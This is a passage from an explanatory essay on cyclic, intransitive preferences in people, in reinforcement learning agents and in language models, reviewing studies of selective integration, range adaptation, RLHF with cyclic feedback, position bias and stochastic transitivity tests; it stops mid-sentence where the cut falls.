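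However, finding few significant violations is not the same as finding evidence for transitivity. Ranyard and colleagues summarize analyses that compare how well transitive and unrestricted models predict choices, rather than only testing whether the transitive model can be rejected. These analyses gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students, and against the stricter condition for three. Across four later repetitions of his experiment, they gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over 20% of participants, and against the stricter condition for about a quarter.

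Ranyard and colleagues also fitted two models that allow cycles. In one, people ignore differences below some threshold, as Tversky suggested. In the other, they weigh every difference, but not in proportion to its size. For two thirds of the people for whom the models made predictions, the best fit was a version of one of these models that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity. So some people may cycle between gambles even when they use all the information.

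Passing the stricter test does not prove that someone has a ranking either. A person could follow the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A on half of all days, and the reverse cycle on the rest. This person never has a ranking, but chooses each option half the time in every pair and so passes both tests. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum gives numerical examples of problems with both tests.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) adds evidence from how long people take to choose. People tend to choose more slowly and less reliably when they are close to indifferent. If cycles came from unreliable choices, most of them should include at least one slow choice. In one dataset, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 20 of 95 possible cycles on average, and 54% of those violations involved only fast choices. In another, they violated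 it in about 47 of 306, and 90% of the violations involved only fast choices.

This count cannot rule out a ranking that changes over time, since the adviser could answer quickly every day and still appear to cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method, which combines choice rates with response times to identify cycles that no mixture of rankings, with or without added noise, could produce. They report that a substantial share of the violations in both datasets are of this kind. The method assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, which experiments support in many kinds of task.

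In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the researchers who collected one of those two datasets had measured intransitivity with an index that had no basis in a model of choice. The objection does not apply to the later analysis, which does not use the index.

These studies make it unlikely that all human cycles are statistical artefacts. Genuine cycles probably occur in a minority of people, with gambles chosen to bring them out. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find that the most common cycles run in the opposite direction to the one Tversky looked for. People accept a series of small cuts in prize money for slightly better chances of winning, then give up all of the added chance at once for a much larger prize.

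### Why losing information could help

Even if the cycles are real, they might be errors, but Tsetsos and colleagues argue that the discount that produces them improves accuracy. Their argument depends on where noise enters a decision. Early noise affects the inputs, as when a person misjudges the height of a bar, while late noise affects the running totals after the person has read the bars.

They simulated a chooser who saw twelve pairs of scores for two options. The options' scores averaged 100 and 95, with a standard deviation of 10. The following figures, calculated from those settings, compare a chooser who counts both scores in full with one who halves the lower score in each pair. The last row also adds late noise with a standard deviation of 15 to each total at every step.

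| | No discount | Weaker score halved |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the better option, per pair | 5 | 17 |
| Standard deviation of that lead | 14 | 56 |
| Correct choices without late noise | 89% | 86% |
| Correct choices with late noise | 75% | 84% |

The discount more than triples the better option's average lead, because that option usually wins the pair and keeps its full score. It also makes the lead more erratic, since the worse option sometimes wins more pairs by luck. The discount is therefore a mistake when there is no late noise. When there is, the noise often wipes out the small lead that the better option has without the discount, while the larger lead with the discount survives.

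In the simulations, the best value of w rose as late noise increased. It fell as early noise increased, because the winner of a pair was then less likely to be the better option. If the standard deviation of the scores were 20 instead of 10, the better option would win 57% of pairs rather than 64%, and the chooser would discount it more often.

People seem to follow this pattern. Across the four experiments, with 93 people in total, those with more late noise also had a larger estimated discount, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. To check that their estimation method did not create this relationship, the researchers applied it to simulated choices in which noise and discount were unrelated, and found no correlation. The result fits the idea that people adjust the discount to their own noise, but it doesn't show how they would do so, or that any individual's discount changes when their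 noise does.

A simpler remedy would be to amplify every score. In the example, doubling both scores before adding them would raise accuracy with late noise to 84%, as good as the discount, and tripling them would raise it to 86%. Neither would produce a cycle, because all the scores grow in proportion. Tsetsos and colleagues accept that strong enough amplification could do better than the discount, but assume that the brain cannot amplify that much, because neurons use energy and their firing rates are limited. Their case that the discount is optimal depends on this assumption.

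This makes selective integration an example of the modest claim about adaptive cycles: a noisy agent does best with a rule that sometimes produces cycles, although the cycles themselves bring no benefit. They appear when the options beat one another in a circle, which Tsetsos and colleagues describe as unusual. An agent with less late noise, or with more room to amplify its signals, should discount less and therefore cycle less.

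### Other ways of comparing attributes

A more recent experiment supports the idea that people compare options one attribute at a time, but not this form of it. Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and asked them which sequence had the higher average. The experiment varied how the numbers were paired but kept the numbers in each sequence the same. People were right 74% of the time when the paired numbers were close in size, but only 52% to 53% when some pairs were far apart.

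If people worked out a value for each sequence separately, the pairing could not have mattered. But selective integration did not best describe any participant. Among the basic models, the best for 55% to 60% of participants was one in which people raise the size of each difference between paired numbers to some power, then add up the results. For another 30% to 40%, it was one in which larger differences make the comparison noisier. Models that combined the two did better still.

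Adding up transformed differences can also produce a cycle. Holiday A beats B by 5 on weather and 5 on expense, and loses by 10 on culture. If each difference is raised to the power of one half, A's two advantages add up to 4.5 and its disadvantage counts as 3.2, so A wins and the three holidays form the same cycle as before. If the power is 2, the advantages add up to 50 and the disadvantage counts as 100, so B wins and the cycle reverses. This could explain why one participant in the fourth experiment cycled in the opposite direction. Tsetsos and colleagues describe this participant as swayed by large differences.

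Extra noise alone would not produce a cycle, because people would choose each option half the time when the totals were equal. So the people whom the noise models describe best may be inaccurate without being intransitive. Mezzadri and Woodford did not test for cycles, and adding numbers may differ from judging bars. Their results still weaken the argument that human cycles are a by-product of an optimal rule, because the benefit in simulations came from a rule that their participants did not appear to use.

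### Learning values relative to a partner

Selective integration distorts values at the moment of choice. Relative learning distorts them earlier, while people are finding out what each option pays. In a common model of this process, called range adaptation, the learner converts each reward R into its position between the worst and best outcomes in its context:

relative reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

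Suppose a person learns about four options in two fixed pairs. The options sometimes give nothing, so the rewards range from 0 to 10 points in one pair and from 0 to 1 point in the other.

| Option | Partner | Reward | Average points | Average relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75% chance of 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | A | 25% chance of 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | D | 75% chance of 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
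| D | C | 25% chance of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In points, A is better than B by 5, but C is better than D by only 0.5, which a noisy learner could easily miss. After rescaling, both differences are 0.5, so the person can learn the pair with small stakes as easily as the pair with large ones. But when the person has to choose between B and C, the relative values favour C, which yields 1.75 points less on average.

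*Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning at the cost of irrational preferences* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people learned to choose between paired options that involved gains or losses, with large or small stakes. The model that best described their learning scaled outcomes to their range and measured them from a reference point, so that avoiding a loss could count as a success. This helped people learn when they faced losses or small stakes, but led to apparently irrational choices when the researchers put the options into new pairs. The effect built up gradually and was stronger when people received more information about outcomes.

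Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, found the same kind of context effect in every country, among 561 people in total. Because C pays out three times as often as B, the researchers also checked whether a dislike of risk could explain choosing C. They offered people matching choices as lotteries, with the chances and prizes stated. Risk aversion in the lotteries did not explain the poor choices in the learning task. It also varied between countries, whereas the context effect was present in all of them.

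Range adaptation may not be the right explanation. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) proposes that people give themselves an extra reward for reaching a goal, such as getting the best outcome available. One point then feels like a success if the alternative was nothing, and a failure if the alternative was ten. Across seven datasets, this model explained people's choices at least as well as range adaptation did. The two models differ most in how they value middling options. If three options are worth 0, 5 and 10 points, range adaptation gives the middle one a relative reward of 0.5, but someone whose goal is to get the best outcome receives no extra reward for choosing it.

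If people store one value for each option, both accounts predict misrankings but no cycles. Someone whose stored values fall halfway between the relative rewards in the example and the average points divided by ten will rank the options A, C, B, D. That person will consistently choose C over B and earn fewer points as a result.

Storing a separate value for each pair would not make range adaptation produce cycles either. The formula never reverses the order of the two options in a pair, so a person who had learned every pair thoroughly would choose correctly in all of them. A cycle would require something that reverses that order, such as the differences in hunger in the earlier example with three identical foods. Researchers have also given language models learning tasks like these, and the models' errors between re-paired options should also be read as signs of a distorted ranking, unless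 a test of all the pairs in a set of three shows that no ranking fits.

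## Artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning

Few researchers have looked for cycles in the choices of agents trained by reinforcement learning, although programs are easier to test for cycles than animals or people. Trained agents acquire habits that could lead to cycles, such as comparing options with one another and adjusting to what their surroundings offer. But in the tests that come closest to looking for cycles so far, the agents' choices mostly fit a ranking.

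### An agent that pays to compare gambles

Chen, Chang and Howes (2021), in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, trained neural networks to choose among three gambles, each with some chance of winning a prize. The agent cannot see directly which gamble is worth most on average. It has to gather information, using two types of action:

- A calculation estimates one gamble's expected value, which is its chance multiplied by its prize, with a random error.
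- A comparison reports which of two gambles has the better chance, or which has the larger prize. With some probability, the report is random.

The agent can choose from three calculations and six comparisons, each of which slightly reduces its reward. Choosing a gamble ends the trial. The agent receives a reward of 1 if that gamble has the highest expected value and −1 if it doesn't, so it has to learn when more information is worth the lost reward.

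Of three trained agents, one could only calculate each gamble's value, one could only compare gambles, and one could do both. Without noise, all three came close to the best possible result. At every noise level tested, the agent that could do both chose more valuable gambles than either of the others. When an agent's estimates are unreliable, comparing the options gives it information that separate valuations miss.

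This agent also showed the attraction effect, a well-known quirk of human choice. In a typical example, two gambles have the same expected value, but the target has a better chance of winning and the competitor has a larger prize. When a decoy is added with a slightly worse chance and a slightly smaller prize than the target, people tend to choose the target over the competitor, and the agent did too.

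The decoy's position is evidence about how much random gambles are worth, even when only the comparisons between their chances and prizes are known. In training, the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the prizes averaged 19.6 with a typical spread of 5. If the decoy is next to the target, the target has the best chance and the middle prize, while the competitor has the worst chance and the largest prize. Among random gambles ranked this way, the target is worth 14.7 on average and the competitor 6.0. If the decoy is next to the competitor, the averages are 11.5 for the target and 11.9 for the competitor. This evidence is misleading in a test where the experimenter has made the target and competitor equal.

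The agent's behaviour fits this explanation. The attraction effect grew when calculations were noisier and shrank when comparisons were noisier or the penalty for gathering information was larger. Chen and colleagues adjusted the noise and penalties until the agent's choices resembled people's, so the resemblance is partly a result of fitting. However, a single policy with one group of settings reproduced the attraction effect and two other menu effects seen in people.

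None of this is a cycle, because the agent always chose among three gambles and a cycle can appear only in choices between pairs. But an agent trained this way on pairs might well cycle, because a comparison shows which gamble has the better chance but not by how much. Suppose that gambles A, B and C are worth 10, 10.6 and 11.2, that A has the best chance and C the worst, and that the agent's comparisons add 1 to its estimate for the gamble with the better chance. On average, A then leads B by 0.4, B leads C by 0.4, and C leads A by 0.2. The most common human cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found run in the same direction.

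### A learner that remembers one payoff

Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, proved that a much simpler learner can have intransitive preferences. This learner has a permanent bias towards each option, equal to the option's average payoff. To this it adds only its most recent payoff, and only for the option it has just chosen. It then picks each option with a probability proportional to

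exp((bias + last payoff) / β),

where β sets how random its choices are. Over many trials, the share of choices that go to each option settles down. The learner prefers one option to another if it picks that option more than half the time.

A constructed example with β = 10 shows how a cycle arises. A sure thing pays $2. A coin toss wins or loses $50. A long shot has a 20% chance of winning $140 and otherwise loses $20, for an average gain of $12.

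| Pair | Chance of leaving the first after choosing it | Chance of leaving the second after choosing it | Long-run share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing, coin toss | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| Coin toss, long shot | 51% | 55% | 52% |
| Long shot, sure thing | 58% | 69% | 54% |

The learner almost always stays with the coin toss after a win and leaves it after a loss, so it leaves about half the time whatever the alternative is. The sure thing never produces a big win or loss, so the learner's bias towards the alternative matters much more there. It leaves the sure thing 40% of the time for the coin toss but 69% of the time for the long shot. Perepelitsa's proof uses the same difference in sensitivity. It starts with two lotteries that tie but differ in how strongly a better alternative affects them, then constructs a third that beats the more sensitive one and loses to the other.

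This cycle has no benefit. When the learner chooses between the coin toss and the long shot, it earns less than half of the $12 it could average by always taking the long shot. The preferences are not completely unreasonable, though, because Perepelitsa also proved that the learner never prefers a lottery whose payoffs are consistently worse than the other's.

The cycle disappears as the learner's memory grows, because an average over many payoffs hardly changes from one trial to the next. With a very long memory, the learner in the example would choose the long shot over the sure thing 88% of the time and over the coin toss 92% of the time, and it would choose the sure thing over the coin toss 60% of the time. Deep reinforcement learning usually makes small adjustments based on many rewards, which is closer to the long-memory case. The proof therefore shows that trial-and-error learning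 does not guarantee transitive choice, but it is only weak evidence that large neural networks will cycle for this reason.

### Agents trained on cyclic preferences

In the examples so far, the rewards themselves were consistent. Developers often train language models on people's judgements instead, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score each answer, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. But pooled human judgements can form a cycle that no scores can represent.

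Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested an alternative without a reward model. Their agent plays against itself, and the reward for each attempt is the share of the agent's recent attempts that it beats. In one experiment, the agent chose among three options and received preferences pooled from three simulated groups. If 20% of people prefer A to B, 50% prefer B to C, and 30% prefer C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs, the pooled preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent.

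No single option is stable, because another always beats it, but a mixture can be. In this example, an agent that picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% does as well as any rival on average. Across a range of group sizes, the self-play agent's choices, averaged over training, almost exactly matched the stable mixture. An agent trained with a reward model instead settled on one option, as one would expect when a ranking is used to represent a cycle.

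In a separate experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with an artificial rule under which an attempt lost to any other that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, as seen from the centre. The rule also rewarded getting away from the centre, up to a certain distance. Over tens of millions of training steps, the robot's finishing position moved repeatedly around the circle.

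The circling took place during training. At any moment, the robot's policy led it to a particular part of the circle, and further training favoured a part slightly ahead. Neither experiment gave a finished agent the choices between A and B, B and C, and C and A. The robot shows that a cyclic training signal can keep an agent's behaviour changing indefinitely, so the behaviour a developer ends up with depends on when training stops.

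### Agents that forage

In the foraging models, an agent must judge the value of its time from the rewards its surroundings offer. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues showed in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) that neural networks can learn to do something similar. They trained 12 agents in a virtual field with two patches of reward. A patch yields less the longer the agent stays, and entering one patch refills the other, so the agent must decide when to leave a shrinking reward and travel, unrewarded, to the other patch.

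An agent should leave a patch earlier when patches are close together, because it can expect a higher average reward. The trained agents stayed about 9.6 steps longer for every extra metre between patches. They also stayed about 16 steps longer than is optimal under the standard foraging model, as people and animals often do. Most of this excess seems to come from the agents' discounting of later rewards, because their behaviour was close to the best policy once Wispinski and colleagues accounted for this discounting.

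Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, gave their agents bodily needs. In their simulated world, an agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. At each step its reward is

0.1 × (1 + health + food + drink + energy),

where each need counts as +1 if it is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below. An agent with every need satisfied earns 0.5 per step, while a hungry agent that is otherwise well earns 0.3. A meal is therefore worth much more when food is low.

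Skilled agents spaced out their meals, eating about once every 95 steps. After exploring a new area, they returned directly to feeding places they remembered. They favoured places where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. The same network without a working memory did much worse.

These agents can observe their own hunger, so they have less reason than the starlings to confuse the value of a food with their need for it. Neither team tested for cycles, but both showed that training can make agents sensitive to their surroundings and needs, as adaptive cycles would require.

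### The closest tests of consistency

The best evidence on how consistently trained agents choose comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and retrained most of them with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes for each pair.

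Each training maze contained only one object, so nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. Brown and Young nevertheless found that a single score per object predicted most choices. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. The scores also reflected the order of training, since agents continued to value features of their first goal after learning to pursue the second.

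This is good evidence against widespread cycles, but it doesn't show how many there were. Some of the wrong predictions probably come from pairs in which the agent had almost no preference, and others could come from real cycles. Each agent's choices contain 2,024 triples of objects, so the cycles could be counted directly, as they were for worms and fruit flies.

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, provide further evidence that trained networks rank their options. They trained 20 networks on five tasks that involved choosing between goods that varied in quantity and, in some tasks, in the probability of receiving them. All 20 learned to compute a value for each offer and pick the offer with the highest value. They trained ten other networks on offers in which quantity and probability never varied together, and these networks still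 chose well when both varied.

In most tasks, these networks received all the offers at once, so they could in principle have learned a separate value for each offer on each menu. But training did not favor this, because an offer's value never depended on the alternatives and there were too many combinations to memorize easily. Their choices were consistent, as the foraging models lead us to expect in such an environment.

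As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained agents by reinforcement learning in an environment that favours cyclic choices and then tested them on every pair of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly finds no study that directly applies economists' standard consistency tests to language models trained with several newer methods of learning from preferences.

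### Training that would reward a cycle

A cycle earns an agent more reward if the menu predicts which options will come next, as in the three foraging worlds. The agent has to learn that its time is worth more in some worlds than in others, and Wispinski and colleagues' agents learned to adjust to such differences. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) adds that networks with memory, trained on a series of related tasks, learn to exploit links between the rewards for different options. A network could plausibly use the menu as a clue in the same way.

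Whether training would find the cycle is less certain. Ordinary training could easily miss a gain as small as the one in the worked example, especially if the agent discounts later rewards. A fair test would need foods and worlds that make the gain larger.

Hidden states can also make a cycle of choices adaptive if the menu carries information about current rewards that the agent can't observe directly, as it does for the program on the adviser's campus. A network that stores values for each menu can learn such a cycle. If the developer lets the program observe the day, it can learn to choose the nearest place directly, though it may still rely on the menu.

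The third possibility is a reward signal that is itself cyclic. Pooled human preferences can be cyclic, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that most methods of learning from human feedback reduce these preferences to scores and so assume transitivity. Newer methods compare answers in pairs and can represent a cycle, but ranking ten answers then takes 45 comparisons instead of ten scores.

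A reward model can still reward cyclic choices, even though its scores rank the possible answers to each prompt. The score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so the answer "A" can receive one score when the prompt offers A or B and another when it offers A or C. Across three prompts, the scores can therefore reward A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A developer can create a cyclic reward by accident. Suppose the student offers the adviser every pair of places equally often on each day, and the adviser still cannot see the day. The developer gives it 1 point whenever it picks the nearer place. As before, A is nearer than B on two days out of three, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. A program that follows this cycle scores 67%, while the best fixed ranking scores 56%.

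But if the walks to the nearest, middle and farthest places take one, two and three minutes, each place is two minutes away on average. The cycle earns more points without saving the adviser any time. Chen and colleagues also rewarded their agent for picking the best option rather than for how much it was worth, and the self-play agent's reward was its share of wins. Such rewards can favour cycles whenever the agent is uncertain about the options. If the developer scored the program by minutes walked, cycling would bring no advantage.

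### Training that would leave a cycle unpunished

Noise and limited capacity can make a choice rule useful even though the cycles it produces have no benefit themselves. Chen and colleagues' agent earned more by comparing gambles, and selective integration can improve a noisy chooser's accuracy. In both cases, training would preserve the rule as long as its benefits outweighed the harm from occasional bad choices.

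However, noise doesn't always favour a rule that can cycle. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated competition between ways of valuing gambles. When choices were very noisy, a strategy that overvalued large prizes did better than accurate valuation, probably because it widened the gaps between options and so reduced the effect of noise. This strategy distorts each gamble's value in the same way on every menu, so it produces a biased ranking instead of a cycle. The simulation used natural selection rather than reinforcement learning, but a trained network could reduce the effect of noise in the same way.

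Training also has no direct effect on choices between items that never appear together. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) analyses how a simple model of neural network learning handles such pairs. The model learns from examples which of two items should come first. It gives every item a score, and for pairs that weren't in its training examples, it picks the item with the higher score. For pairs that were, it can also memorize a correction.

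The balance between scores and memory depends on a number between 0 and 1, which measures how far the network treats each pair as a unit. At 0, the model has only a ranking and cannot learn a cycle. At 1, it can memorize any cycle but cannot generalize to new pairs. Typical values for simple networks are between 0 and 0.3. Cheng and Lippl also trained language models on ordered lists with one exception, and the models made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

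A further calculation with the same type of model shows that it can cycle even when its training examples don't, because a memorized choice can conflict with the scores. Suppose the true order is ten strong options, then A, B and C, then ten weak options. The model learns that A beats B and loses to each strong option, and that C loses to B and beats each weak option. The training examples never pair A with C, and each strong or weak option appears in only one pair.

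With the balance at 0.15, a typical value for one common type of network, the model can learn all 22 training pairs. But A lost ten of its eleven comparisons and C won ten of its eleven, so A's score is −0.41 and C's is +0.41. The model therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, although its training examples are consistent with a single ranking. With these settings, four strong and four weak options are enough to produce the cycle.

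The cause resembles the context effect in starlings, except that a network can combine distorted values with memorized pairs, and this combination produces the cycle here. The mistake does not reduce the agent's reward until someone offers it A and C together.

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could learn an order from examples in their input. Those trained only on neighbouring pairs did not infer the order of more distant pairs. If a network has learned to choose A over B and B over C but chooses arbitrarily between A and C, it has an even chance of choosing C and completing a cycle.

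Transformers that also trained on distant pairs did learn to infer the order. Including more pairs in training should therefore remove many accidental cycles, although Brown and Young's agents chose fairly consistently between unfamiliar pairs without this extra training. But no developer can include every pair. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and an agent that acts in the world will meet far more than a hundred options.

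## Measurements of consistency in language models

Researchers have given language models many thousands of pairwise choices. Developers train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning, so the results are the closest evidence available on systems in wide use. The most capable models rarely choose in cycles, and some apparent cycles come only from the order in which the options were listed. However, these models often break stricter rules of consistency.

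### Slot machines judged by their partners

The first experiments tested whether language models learn relative values, as starlings and people do. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models play eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines paid about $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, $27 and $30 in the third, and $33 and $36 in the fourth. Each model played each pair five times, choosing one machine and then seeing what both had paid. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the prompt, which listed every earlier payoff. The researchers then offered it all 28 possible pairs without further feedback.

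A player who chooses by payoff will take the $21 machine over the $18 machine. A player who remembers only which machine was better in each original pair will take the $18 machine, because it paid more than its partner and the $21 machine did not. GPT-4 Turbo tended to make this mistake when the two machines differed by $3, although by the end of the learning phase it chose correctly in the original pairs almost 99% of the time. Llama-2-70B chose at close to chance in these mixed pairs. Hayes and colleagues left out the other two models, which had learned the original pairs poorly.

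The bias depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. When the record of past rounds stated how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner, the bias grew in both models. With this wording, Llama-2-70B chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in only 6 of 30 games. When the researchers asked the models to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing, the bias disappeared. The models could evidently work out the payoffs from the prompt, but did not reliably do so unless asked.

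*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), by the same team of Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, extended the test to five games, four models and 1,200 runs. One game used eight machines in four pairs like those above. In 16 of the 28 final choices, one machine had been the better of its pair and the other had been the worse of its pair. A perfect player would choose the previously better machine in 10 of the 16, or 62.5%. The models chose it 72.1% of the time with a plain record of payoffs and 92.6% when the record also stated the comparisons. Across the five games, the bias was statistically significant in two with the plain record and in four with the comparisons.

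Averaged over all the games, the comparisons raised the models' accuracy in the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the final test from 77.1% to 73.4%. People face the same trade-off when they learn relative values.

Hayes and colleagues could describe the models' behaviour well with a simple learner that stores one value for each machine and updates it after every payoff, using

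subjective reward = (1 − ω) × absolute reward + ω × relative reward,

where the relative reward compares a payoff with the others in the same round and ω sets how much that comparison counts. A learner of this kind can put the $18 machine above the $33 machine, but it still has a ranking.

Reinforcement learning may not be the source of the bias. The team found preliminary evidence of relative values inside a model that had only been pretrained to predict text, with no later training on feedback. All of these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers asked for answers without explanations. Many models released since then reason at length before they answer, which resembles the instruction that removed the bias, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how newer models would behave.

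### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for cyclic preferences by asking which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The team presented pairs in both orders and pooled the answers to calculate how often the model chose one outcome over the other. They then calculated the probability that a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes would form a cycle. This probability would be 25% for random preferences. It fell steeply as models became larger and more capable, and was below 1% for the largest.

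Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function with some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of random variation σ(x), and the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages, measured against their combined variation, into a probability. This description fitted the larger models better than the smaller ones.

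A model gives up nothing by stating a hypothetical preference, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required 20 models to carry out whichever task they chose. In one test, the models picked which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. The researchers sorted the questions into ten categories of twenty and paired each question with the one in the same position in every other category, giving 900 pairs and 2,400 possible triples. They then measured the share of these triples that were cyclic. More capable models had a smaller share, with a correlation of −0.67. In a second test, the models chose between professional tasks, such as jobs from real estate or finance.

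Some of these cycles could be due to chance, because the models' answers are partly random. For example, a model could have a consistent ranking but follow it loosely, choosing A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70%, and A over C 84%. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the three answers will form a cycle about 15% of the time. A count of cycles therefore needs a baseline. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, built two for a study of eight models' preferences among 200 films. In the first, every choice is a coin flip. The second simulates a model with a single ranking and the amount of randomness seen in the real model's choices. Only more cycles than in the second baseline would suggest that a model lacks a single ranking.

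More capable models may cycle less just because they are more decisive. Wang and colleagues found that the strength of the models' preferences also rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.51. A model that chooses A over B 95% of the time produces accidental cycles much less often than one that chooses A 55% of the time. So if most cycles come from noise and near-ties, we would expect them to fall as capability rises.

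### How the order of the options creates false cycles

Many language models favour an option because of its place in the prompt. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first, and a researcher shows it each pair from a set of three options once, randomizing the order within each pair. Each choice is then random, and on average a quarter of such triples will be cyclic even though the model has no preferences among the options.

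A weaker tendency to favor the first option can also make a model's choices intransitive. Suppose A is worth 2 points to a model, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and being listed first adds 1.5 points to an option's value. The model always picks A over C, but in the other two pairs it picks whichever option is listed first. If B is listed before A, and C before B, the model picks A over C, C over B, and B over A.

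Position bias can also hide a lack of preferences. If the researcher always lists A before B and C, and B before C, a model that always picks the first option will appear to have the consistent ranking A, B, C.

Wang and colleagues found a large position bias in several of the models they tested. They measured it in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A bias of 200 points means that a model choosing between two equally good options has a 76% chance of picking the one in the favoured position. With the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first task. Models that reason before answering had an average bias of about 100 points on these tasks, compared with over 400 for models that do not.

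Wang and colleagues randomized the order of each pair but counted cycles in the raw choices, so position bias affects the count. When they excluded models with a bias of 200 or more, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for the Quora questions. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models. They still prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent values. That is reasonable for judging how dependable a model's choices are. But a tendency to choose the first option is not evidence of a circular preference among tasks, and the trend with capability is much less certain once the most biased models are excluded.

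A better remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) did in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and measured how strongly each model leaned towards the first option. If being the better portfolio adds 1 unit to the lean towards an option and coming first adds 3, the lean towards the first option is 1 + 3 = 4 when the better portfolio comes first and −1 + 3 = 2 when it comes second. The model picks the first option both times, but half the difference between the two measurements, (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, gives the better portfolio's advantage without the effect of position.

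Buchanan and Foster used these corrected figures to test transitivity. They took sets of three portfolios in which the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checked whether the third choice agreed with it. Random choices would agree half the time. The share that agreed ranged from 0.957 to 1.000 in eleven of the twelve models. The paper's text gives this range for all twelve, but its table of results lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857.

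The test was fairly easy, since each portfolio had only two numbers to weigh, and a formula with one setting for risk aversion described most of the models' choices well. The models did much worse on two other checks:

- When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position. Gemma 4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite picked the same position almost every time.
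- When the researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, the odds between the original two shifted in every model. The average score for Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and the score for Gemma 4 to a factor of about 15.

A language model's valuation of an option can therefore depend on the other options available. In these tests, the other options mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another, rather than which one it preferred. Buchanan and Foster note that such shifts change a model's choices only when it is close to indifferent.

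### Failing the strong test without a cycle

Strong stochastic transitivity can detect changes in a preference's strength even when its direction stays the same. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied it to seven models with freely downloadable weights. In each of four tasks, the models compared pairs drawn from 50 items: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings.

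They measured failures in three steps:

1. Sort the items by how often each one wins against all the others.
2. For every triple i, j, k in that order, take the larger of P(i,j) and P(j,k), and subtract P(i,k). Count the result as zero if it is negative.
3. Average the results over all triples.

Chance will produce some shortfall, so Chawla and colleagues simulated choosers whose preferences depend only on how far apart two items are in the ranking. The real models' shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained significant when the researchers analyzed each wording and presentation order separately, so position bias does not explain it.

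These failures are compatible with the rarity of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because a model can fail the strong test and still have a ranking. Suppose its scores for three isotopes average 2 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. The scores for A and B vary with a standard deviation of 1, but the model knows little about C, whose score varies with a standard deviation of 5. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used then gives:

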